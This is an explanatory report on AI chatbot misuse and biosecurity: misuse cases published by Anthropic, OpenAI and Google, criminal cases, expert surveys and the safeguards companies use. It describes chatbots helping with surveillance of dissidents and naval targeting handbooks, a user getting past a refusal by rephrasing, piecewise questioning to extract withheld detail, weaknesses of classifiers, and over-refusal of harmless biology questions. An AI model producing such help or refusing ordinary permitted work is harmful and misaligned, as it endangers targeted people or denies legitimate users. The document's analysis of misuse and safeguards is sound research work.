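In geopolitics, a single exchange with a chatbot seldom reveals what the user is trying to do. Someone planning a surprise party might ask when a colleague's birthday is, which restaurant the colleague likes and whether it has a private room. Each question reveals little, but a person who hears all three will guess that a party is planned. A filter that examines one message at a time may miss such a pattern.

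In one of Anthropic's cases, a self-described defence writer in China who led a team of three asked Claude, over dozens of sessions, about foreign microwave weapons, their parts and the companies that supply them. The information was public but spread over more than a dozen databases and other sources. Claude helped rank the sources by credibility, narrow down the likely supplier of one component, and write a 23-page report for senior officials. An engineer or journalist could have asked many of the same questions.

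In another case, someone used an account that Anthropic links to a local state security bureau in China to produce daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups. The user asked for the route of a democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anyone who wanted to attend would need the same details, but a security service that follows dissidents abroad could use them to help identify or intimidate those who did.

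Claude's refusals were inconsistent in these cases. It declined to write a weekly report for a user connected with the police, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as interrogation and close monitoring. That answer was harmful on its own, so a filter that examined single messages should have had a chance to catch it.

An account linked to Iran used Claude to collect public information about American naval forces in the region, including details from the captions of military photographs, the public identifiers of ships and aircraft, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. Claude also helped to write software that compiled the information into handbooks for choosing targets. The captions were already public, but the handbooks saved a hostile force the work of finding and combining thousands of small facts.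 Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

The procurement case looked even more ordinary. A manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses, compare prices and write requests for quotes, sometimes for around 40 items in one tender. Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to detect because each request seems mundane. The purpose became clear only in briefings for the manager's director, which openly described a way round European trade controls.

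Even a long series of questions may not show what someone is doing. Suppose that one user in a million is collecting information for a hostile state, and that such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each of ten questions. If the questions are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The chance that someone who asks all ten is working for a hostile state rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That could justify a closer look, but about 999 out of 1,000 users with the same pattern would still be innocent. An investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as a document that states the purpose.

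### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar accumulation of small requests. Accounts probably based in China asked ChatGPT where US federal agencies have their offices, how their staff are spread across the states, and which websites economics and finance professionals use. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The same accounts had it write flattering emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, a common way for intelligence services to approach possible recruits. OpenAI could not tell whether the users sent the emails, and found no sign that anyone replied.

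The same report shows that a refusal may achieve little. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. ChatGPT's help with editing also let OpenAI see a much larger operation, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

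A chatbot can also answer only part of a request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT left out how to collect the data but wrote about 500 words on storing and managing it, which is still part of surveillance.

Google's reports concentrate on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that in late 2025 attackers used AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malicious software faster. Google (2026) says it disabled accounts connected with this activity. Security Affairs reports in *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* that a North Korea-linked group used Google's Gemini model to gather intelligence on targets.

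### Criminal cases and lawsuits

A chatbot's technical answer contributed to an attack only if the attacker asked for it, received it and acted on it, and it made a difference only if the attacker would have done worse without it. The evidence in the cases below does not establish all of this.

In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group with ricin, a lethal plant toxin. According to The Star, a lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment. The Star does not report what the chatbots told him or whether it helped.

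According to Pearl, The New York Times reported in July 2026 that members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, had asked a chatbot how to adapt motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. The members also practised a great deal, and Pearl points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too. If the report is correct, the advice was useful, but there is no way to tell how much the chatbot contributed to the group's success.

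In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings. The alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes (PBS, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support. The filing of a lawsuit does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the shootings. Pearl describes most of the help chatbots have allegedly given criminals as general advice and encouragement, which is a different danger from expert instruction.

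Chat records could give investigators better evidence than they usually have about a book or a web search, because the records show the exact question and answer. The doctors in the bromide case had no chat record.

### What the public record leaves out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and are not typical of misuse. Such cases show what can happen, but not how often. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes many cases may also appear to have a worse problem than one that publishes none.

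Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret its report. The company concludes that the most advanced biological help should be offered only to users whom providers have vetted, and it already sells products on that basis. Some of its cases involve customers or competitors in China, where it does not offer Claude. The findings may still be true, but outsiders cannot check them while the names and conversations remain secret. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the media repeat such unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions.

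Letting an independent reviewer read a sample of the conversations in confidence would address much of this complaint. The reviewer could count refusals as well as failures, check whether specialists agreed about the danger, and publish the totals without hazardous detail. Comparing a random sample with the cases a company had selected would also show how unusual those cases were.

Even then, the reviewer could see only what the companies see. Companies agree not to store some customers' conversations, and a careful user may never write anything that attracts attention. None of the biology cases in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept such users away, or the users who got past them may have been harder to detect.

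Use of open-weight models is the largest gap. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machine, where the developer has no record of the questions. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI uncovered relied partly on such models. Anthropic banned a user who had built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system kept working because it ran on local models. If stricter safeguards push more people towards open-weight models, companies could report fewer cases while misuse stays the same or grows.

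## Does a chatbot add to what is already public?

A determined person could find most of the facts a chatbot gives elsewhere, but a chatbot can find them quickly, explain them and help when something goes wrong. People who accept both points still disagree about the danger, mainly because they disagree about how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from not knowing what to do.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

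The marginal risk of a chatbot is the danger it adds to what people can already do with books, search engines and human advisers. For example, a chatbot that copies out a lock-picking guide from the public library gives a burglar no new information, even if the answer looks alarming.

How much a chatbot adds depends on what it is compared with. Most uplift trials compare a chatbot with the internet alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with open-weight models that anyone can already download, and calls Beam's added contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial".

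This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding Beam would not remove the models people already have. But repeating it for each new model can hide a large total change. Suppose each of ten new models makes success at some task 5% more likely than the model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model makes success about 63% more likely than it was at the start. Researchers need a fixed baseline, such as the internet without chatbots, to measure what chatbots as a whole have added.

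### The case that chatbots add little

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so finding them was never the main difficulty. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies then available and found none that clearly showed chatbot users doing better than people with the internet alone. It adds that information matters mostly at an early stage. An attacker also needs training, equipment and materials, and some estimates put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide.

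The review covered very few trials, all too small to rule out a useful effect. Four of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models. The review also concerned the models of 2024. Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the risk from AI altogether "would be irresponsible". Novices with newer chatbots have since done far better on written biology tests, though the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit. This later evidence supports the argument about training and equipment more than the argument about information.

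Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn through something like an apprenticeship. He says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that having the recipe does not mean you can bake a soufflé.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, describes how a Soviet institute sent a factory in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon. The factory's staff were professionals with state funding, but they needed five years to produce it. They made little progress until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and then spent another three years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions.

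She argues that some of this knowledge belongs to no single person. A team develops habits that no member could fully describe, and these tend to disappear when the team breaks up. If so, nobody could have written them down for a model to learn. According to a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024), she also argues that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

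The usual example outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with laboratories, plenty of money and members with scientific degrees. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The group had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

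Aum's failures show that money and degrees are not enough. But the group failed in 1993 partly because of scientific mistakes, some of which a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. Its secrecy also made it harder for members to learn from one another. A chatbot could not have replaced a well-run team, but it would have let each member ask questions without telling a colleague. Aum had no such adviser, so its case does not show how much one would have helped.

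### The case that gathering and explaining matter

A published fact is useful only to someone who knows it exists, can find it, can tell it from the false versions and can see how it applies. On biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that instructions may already be online, but AI can make them more detailed, tailored or accessible. A chatbot will also answer many versions of the same question at any hour, while a human expert would lose patience or become suspicious.

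This is much of what worries scientists who test chatbots, such as Relman. Esvelt is particularly concerned that chatbots combine scientific guidance with strategic planning, according to Ynet.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives and working out why something failed, and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words.

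Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he built a bomb with the help of online sources and solved many practical problems in the process. Brent and McKelvey also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus in the laboratory, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

Breivik's example weakens the claim that a complex technical project always needs an apprenticeship. But he managed without a chatbot, so his case is equally good evidence that chatbots are unnecessary. Explosives also don't have to be kept alive, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that contamination and small changes in handling could ruin a batch even in the American and Soviet programmes. Brent and McKelvey assessed the text of the models' guidance but did not watch a beginner try to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley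 objects that a beginner could not tell which parts of such guidance were wrong.

### What three physicists designed from public sources

The argument over public knowledge is older than chatbots. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public sources. Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. None of them had experience with weapons, and the laboratory gave them no secret design information.

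To test an idea, they described the test in writing, and the laboratory told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design, never built, that the laboratory's experts considered workable.

People who think chatbots add little can cite the experiment as evidence that trained people could already find what they needed in a library in the 1960s. They can also argue that building a weapon takes more than a design, since the three physicists never had to obtain nuclear material, which governments guard closely.

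The experiment also supports the other side, because it shows how much skilled people can make of scattered public facts. The physicists spent most of the three person-years finding, understanding and combining those facts, and a chatbot can speed up all of this. They also received informed answers whenever they proposed a test, which no library provides. A chatbot can imitate this feedback, though it may guess the test's result.

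The lesson carries over to biology only in part, because materials may be less of an obstacle there, as Barak argued.

### A chain of steps

A simple model makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

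*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The table applies this to five steps. All the numbers are made up, and the steps other than knowledge are unnamed because they do not represent any real process.

| Step | Without a chatbot | Chatbot helps with knowledge only | Chatbot helps with every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Step B | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Step C | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Step D | 20% | 20% | 30% |
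| Step E | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| All five | 1 in 50,000 | 3 in 50,000 | about 15 in 50,000 |

In the second column, the chatbot triples the chance of getting the knowledge right, which also triples the chance of overall success. This would be true whatever the chances of success at the other steps were. If each of those were 90%, the chance of overall success would rise from about 6.6% to 19.7%, an increase of about 13 percentage points, compared with 0.004 points in the table.

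People often make two arguments together that have different effects in the model. The first is that other barriers remain, which means that the chances at the other steps are small. This keeps the absolute increase small but does not reduce the factor of three. The second is that the facts are already public, which means that the chance at the knowledge step is already high. This does reduce the factor. If that chance is 90% without a chatbot, even a perfect chatbot can raise the total by only about 11%. Much therefore depends on whether "knowledge" means having the right document or understanding what to do with it.

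A tiny absolute increase in the chance of success can still matter when the possible harm is very large. If 100 people a year tried to cause such harm, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be about 0.2%. Tripling each person's chance would raise this to about 0.6%. If each success killed a million people, the expected number of deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 6,000.

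The last column shows the effect if help with knowledge also makes the other steps easier. Raising each of the other four chances by half multiplies the total by another 1.5⁴, or about five, making overall success about 15 times as likely as without a chatbot. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives reasons to expect some effect of this kind, because some knowledge helps people get round problems with equipment and materials, and automated or outsourced laboratory work may reduce those problems anyway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also cites research suggesting that chatbots and specialised biological tools could help at several steps.

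The steps are unlikely to be independent, however. A person who is good at one step tends to be good at the others. As an extreme case, suppose one person in 100 can do all five steps without fail and everyone else fails at all of them. The average chance at each step is then 1%, and multiplying the averages gives one in ten billion, although one person in 100 would actually succeed. On the other hand, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that fitting the steps together is itself difficult, which the simple product leaves out. The model helps show which assumptions matter, but it can't provide a realistic estimate of the risk.

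### Novices or trained people?

Novices greatly outnumber specialists, so even a small improvement in what novices can do might matter. But specialists are much more likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson's model accounts for both facts. In it, the most capable people and organisations are rare, and the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first as capability increases, then quickly, and finally levelling off.

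The next table shows how this works with three groups of people who want to do harm, again with invented numbers. The chatbot moves everyone the same distance along the curve. Each entry gives the figure without a chatbot and then with one.

| Group | Number who try | Chance at each step | Expected successes, five steps | Expected successes, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3,000 | 1.8%, then 4.7% | under 0.001 both times | 54, then 142 |
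| Partly trained | 50 | 50%, then 73% | 1.6, then 10.4 | 25, then 37 |
| Specialists | 2 | 98%, then 99% | 1.8, then 1.9 | 2 both times |

With five steps, the chatbot makes a novice more than 100 times as likely to succeed, but the chance remains negligible. Specialists gain little because they hardly needed help, so almost all the additional danger comes from people with some training. With only one step, novices account for most of the successes. This agrees with Sandberg and Nelson, who found that the most likely perpetrator is highly capable when there are many steps, but that less capable ones quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

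The few historical cases fit this pattern reasonably well. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in Oregon with bacteria that cause food poisoning. They had little expertise, and made 751 people ill but killed none. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were much harder to produce. The FBI concluded that an experienced Army microbiologist had sent them, though some people dispute this.

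A scientific contributor to the International AI Safety Report told podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field has focused too much on novices and that mid-tier actors are the real danger. Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who reviewed the New York Times transcripts, pointed out that experienced people may know how to make a virus but not how to turn it into a weapon. A chatbot may be more useful to such a person, who has one or two gaps to fill, than to a beginner who has to learn everything.

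Another reason to study trained people is that they will probably benefit from a better model first. If so, a trial with novices would detect the risk late. The scientists in Anthropic's 2026 cases also had professional training, although nobody has shown that they intended harm.

Novices still matter. Automated laboratories and outside contractors may remove some of the steps a person has to carry out, and each step removed shifts some of the danger towards less capable people. Trained people also have careers to lose and colleagues who may notice what they are doing, so a higher share of untrained people might be willing to try. The example assumes that this share is the same in every group.

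### What experts expect

Informed people disagree about how worried to be about an AI-assisted biological catastrophe, partly because none has happened for researchers to study, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Surveys can at least show what specialists believe and how much their views differ.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology and 22 leading general forecasters. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how the answer would change under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the experts' median answers.

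| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of customers and orders by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The experts thought that AI could make such an epidemic about five times as likely, but that countermeasures could prevent most of the increase. Most of them did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey.

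The experts' forecasts therefore seem to imply a risk of about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, after o3's result was known, the median was again 0.3%, even though their question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have differed, or people may name a larger increase when asked to imagine a dramatic test result than after seeing one. Either way, the fivefold increase is weak evidence of how much the risk has risen.

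The median also doesn't show how widely Parry and colleagues' forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the result of a future laboratory trial would change the forecasts. If 25% of novices with chatbots completed the core tasks and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. This makes sense if much of the risk has little to do with novices. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which a chatbot that helps beginners would not necessarily make more common. If a third of the original 0.3% came from people whom the chatbot made five times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to 0.7%.

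A more recent survey seems to show broad agreement. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026. In the best-known result, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development (33%) or will within two to three years (37%), while 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so.

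*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) attributes the 70% to a survey of more than 100 experts. But only 25 people answered the question, which was in an optional section on chemical and biological weapons, so the figure represents about 17 people. Most of the 25 were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so their views are better informed, but the sample is still small. The institute recruited only in the United States, through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important issue.

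The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the security specialists did not have to say how large a "meaningful" increase was. They could reasonably have agreed with the statement whether they thought AI had raised the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.5% or to 5%.

Most of the 25 respondents accepted that AI can already help to design pathogens, but many thought that producing and spreading them was still the real obstacle. They also disagreed about whether small groups or states were the greater threat. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one commentator was surprised to find more agreement about the risk among security specialists than among people who work in laboratories or build biological AI models. This may be because laboratory workers are more aware of how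 often experiments fail and security specialists know more about the people who would keep trying after a failure.

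## How do companies decide how much detail to give?

Companies can limit detail by keeping material out of the training text, training the model to withhold some information, adding filters to the finished product, and reserving fuller versions for people they have vetted. Each company chooses these measures mainly by rating how dangerous a model would be without them. Laws in Europe and California now require large developers to explain how they do this, but the companies still set the limits.

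### Leaving text out of the training data

Developers can start limiting what a model is able to reveal before pre-training, by removing dangerous text from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering out text relevant to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the rest. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats but left their performance on other subjects about the same. Even 10,000 steps of further training on threat-related text did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

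The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search might find and use some of what the filter had removed. A more capable model might also work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

Knowledge about pathogens and toxins is dual use, meaning it can help people cause harm or develop medicines. A developer that filtered out all text on these subjects would therefore also remove a good deal of medical knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

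### From refusals to safe-completions

Developers also train models to refuse some requests. The weakness of this method is that the model has to choose between full help and none, based on how the request looks. Someone who asks how to open a certain make of lock without a key may be a burglar or may be locked out of their own house. The model can't keep instructions from the burglar without also keeping them from the person who is locked out.

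OpenAI introduced an alternative called safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains the model based on the content of its answers rather than a guess about the asker's intent. The model may explain a risky subject in general terms but should leave out the operational detail that would let someone act on the answer. During training, each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the product of the two. The table applies this to the lock example, with invented scores.

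| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for that lock | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How such locks work, and how to find a locksmith | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an answer that does badly on one scores low overall, even if it does well on the other. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than o3, which was trained with the older method. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also usually less harmful than o3's.

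The method requires someone to decide where general explanation ends and operational detail begins, and that line is different for a novice and a specialist. Users can also ask follow-up questions to get, piece by piece, details that the model would leave out of a single answer. The Wall Street Journal's investigation reported that some ChatGPT users received instructions about poisons, which suggests that the training did not always work.

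### Classifiers and the problem of rare events

Since training is not fully reliable, companies also check conversations with separate safety classifiers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples produced from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to restrict.

Harmful questions are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. If 100 of 10 million questions are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful questions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

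| | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If the company suspended everyone who asked a flagged question, it would punish up to 100,000 innocent people. Reviewing each flagged question for five minutes would take its staff more than 8,000 hours.

A second check on the flagged questions can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so about one alarm in 12 is true. But the system now misses about ten harmful questions instead of five. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if their developers trained them on similar examples. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes a similar arrangement, in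 which a fast classifier looks for biology and a slower reasoning model then judges the content.

### Fallback to a weaker model

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds to it. With a fallback, a less capable model answers the user instead. Anthropic adopted this approach for Claude Fable 5 and tells users whenever it happens. It argues that an answer from a good older model is far better than a refusal. A company that uses fallbacks can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than one that suspends accounts.

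A fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model is much less useful for doing harm. Fable 5 first fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers questions about biology and chemistry without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored only four percentage points lower than Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so users lose very little when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5 on troubleshooting questions like these. Anthropic says the difference is larger on longer and more original work, so the case for the fallback has to rest on that kind of work. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report got weeks of help from two models weaker than Opus 5.

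### Fuller access for vetted researchers

A filter strict enough to stop a weapons developer will also stop many vaccine researchers, since their questions can be identical. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Companies can instead check who is asking. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions. These institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and the company also reviews their governance, biosafety and security.

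Vetting also has weaknesses. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can share their login details, that oversight standards differ between institutions, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. Selecting institutions also favours large laboratories over independent researchers and those in poorer countries.

### The ratings that trigger these measures

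The largest developers each have a written policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. The table summarises the thresholds for biology and chemistry, with the ratings of some 2026 models and one Google model from late 2025.

| Company | Threshold for strong safeguards | Next threshold | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training in creating known threats | "Critical": help for experts in creating highly dangerous new threats, or a system that can do all the work without people | GPT-5.5 and the August 2026 models: High |
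| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making known weapons | "CB-2": help for experts and in the pursuit of new weapons | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1: strong safeguards, below the next threshold |
| Google | "Alert threshold": an early warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous level | "Critical Capability Level": enough help for people with low to medium resources to add to severe harm | Gemini 3 Pro: alert threshold; Gemini 3.1 Pro: below the critical level |

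The policies look similar, but their categories don't match exactly. According to Marshall and colleagues, Google took precautions with both Gemini models although neither had reached the company's critical level. OpenAI also treats a model as High when it can't rule out the danger, as it did with ChatGPT agent. A company may therefore give a rating out of caution, not because the model has demonstrated the ability.

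Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some other developers compare a new model with current ones, which can hide a gradual rise in risk.

Each company rates its own models and can later raise or lower a rating. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High at its release in August 2025 and reportedly lowered the rating that autumn. New tests may have justified the change, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions. Outsiders would need the test results to judge which mattered more.

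Anthropic has become more cautious. When it first applied its stricter safeguards in 2025, the company said it wanted to target only the worst misuse, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" that a narrow filter was enough, because well-resourced people might seek its models' help with very risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work.

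### How Claude Fable 5 lost and regained biology

Anthropic acted on this doubt when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including a great many that were plainly harmless. Biologists therefore had to wait for the new model, which programmers and office workers got at once. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

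Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers all users and includes interventions for computer security and for attempts to copy the model, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected. If 2% of all sessions were about biology, Anthropic could have diverted every one of them and still stayed under 5%.

Within weeks of the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, saying it had found a way around their safeguards, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it.

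Complaints about the diverted questions began almost immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers, which was sharper because Anthropic had advertised the model's scientific ability. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, writes that users reported harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The founder of a company that helps customers choose between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

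In August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, with staff and outside experts helping to describe harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new examples. The new version has a narrower safety margin, meaning that the classifier diverts fewer questions that are very probably harmless. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People should now have far less trouble with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

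Fable still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which rules it out for most professional biology and drug development. On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists discounts and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could use them only on its Opus-class models.

The access programme came with the next version in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being.

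### What the 85% does not measure

The August figure measures the drop in fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 950 of them harmless and 50 dangerous. The table shows two ways the total could fall to 150.

| | Harmless requests diverted | Dangerous requests diverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
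| New classifier, if it catches the same dangerous requests | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| New classifier, if it misses half of them | 125 | 25 | 150 |

Both count as an 85% reduction, although the second is much worse for safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it has not published how often the classifier misses such requests. It has some reason to be vague, because precise details of what gets through could help people evade the filter. An overall rate would give them little help, though, and would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had sacrificed safety for convenience.

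The 85% figure also doesn't show how many false alarms remain, because Anthropic hasn't said how many there were before the cut. In the earlier example, an 85% cut would reduce about 100,000 false alarms to 15,000, and only one flag in 159 would be a true alarm.

Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September it said the safeguards fired 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, a professional biologist can learn almost nothing from the figure. The figure also doesn't measure whether the extra answers are correct, which is important now that more people can ask Fable about their symptoms.

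### BioTIER compares refusals across companies

Independent tests can provide some of the missing information. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio had 15 specialists write 542 questions and divided the questions into three risk sets.

| Risk set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow group of the most dangerous subjects | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
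| Biomedical dual-use research: useful work with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology: harmless subjects, including general questions about risky ones | 144 | Everyone |

They recommend removing only the first group from training data. An ordinary user's chatbot should refuse the first two groups and answer the third.

Each of 52 models received every question ten times. On the 398 questions that models should refuse, the refusal rate ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strictest models also refused more harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, rather than spread across biology.

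A company can change how much detail its chatbot gives without releasing a new model, and users may never hear of it. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google added a filter outside the model. It still answered harmless questions about as often as before, so a developer can make a model safer without making it much less useful. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68%.

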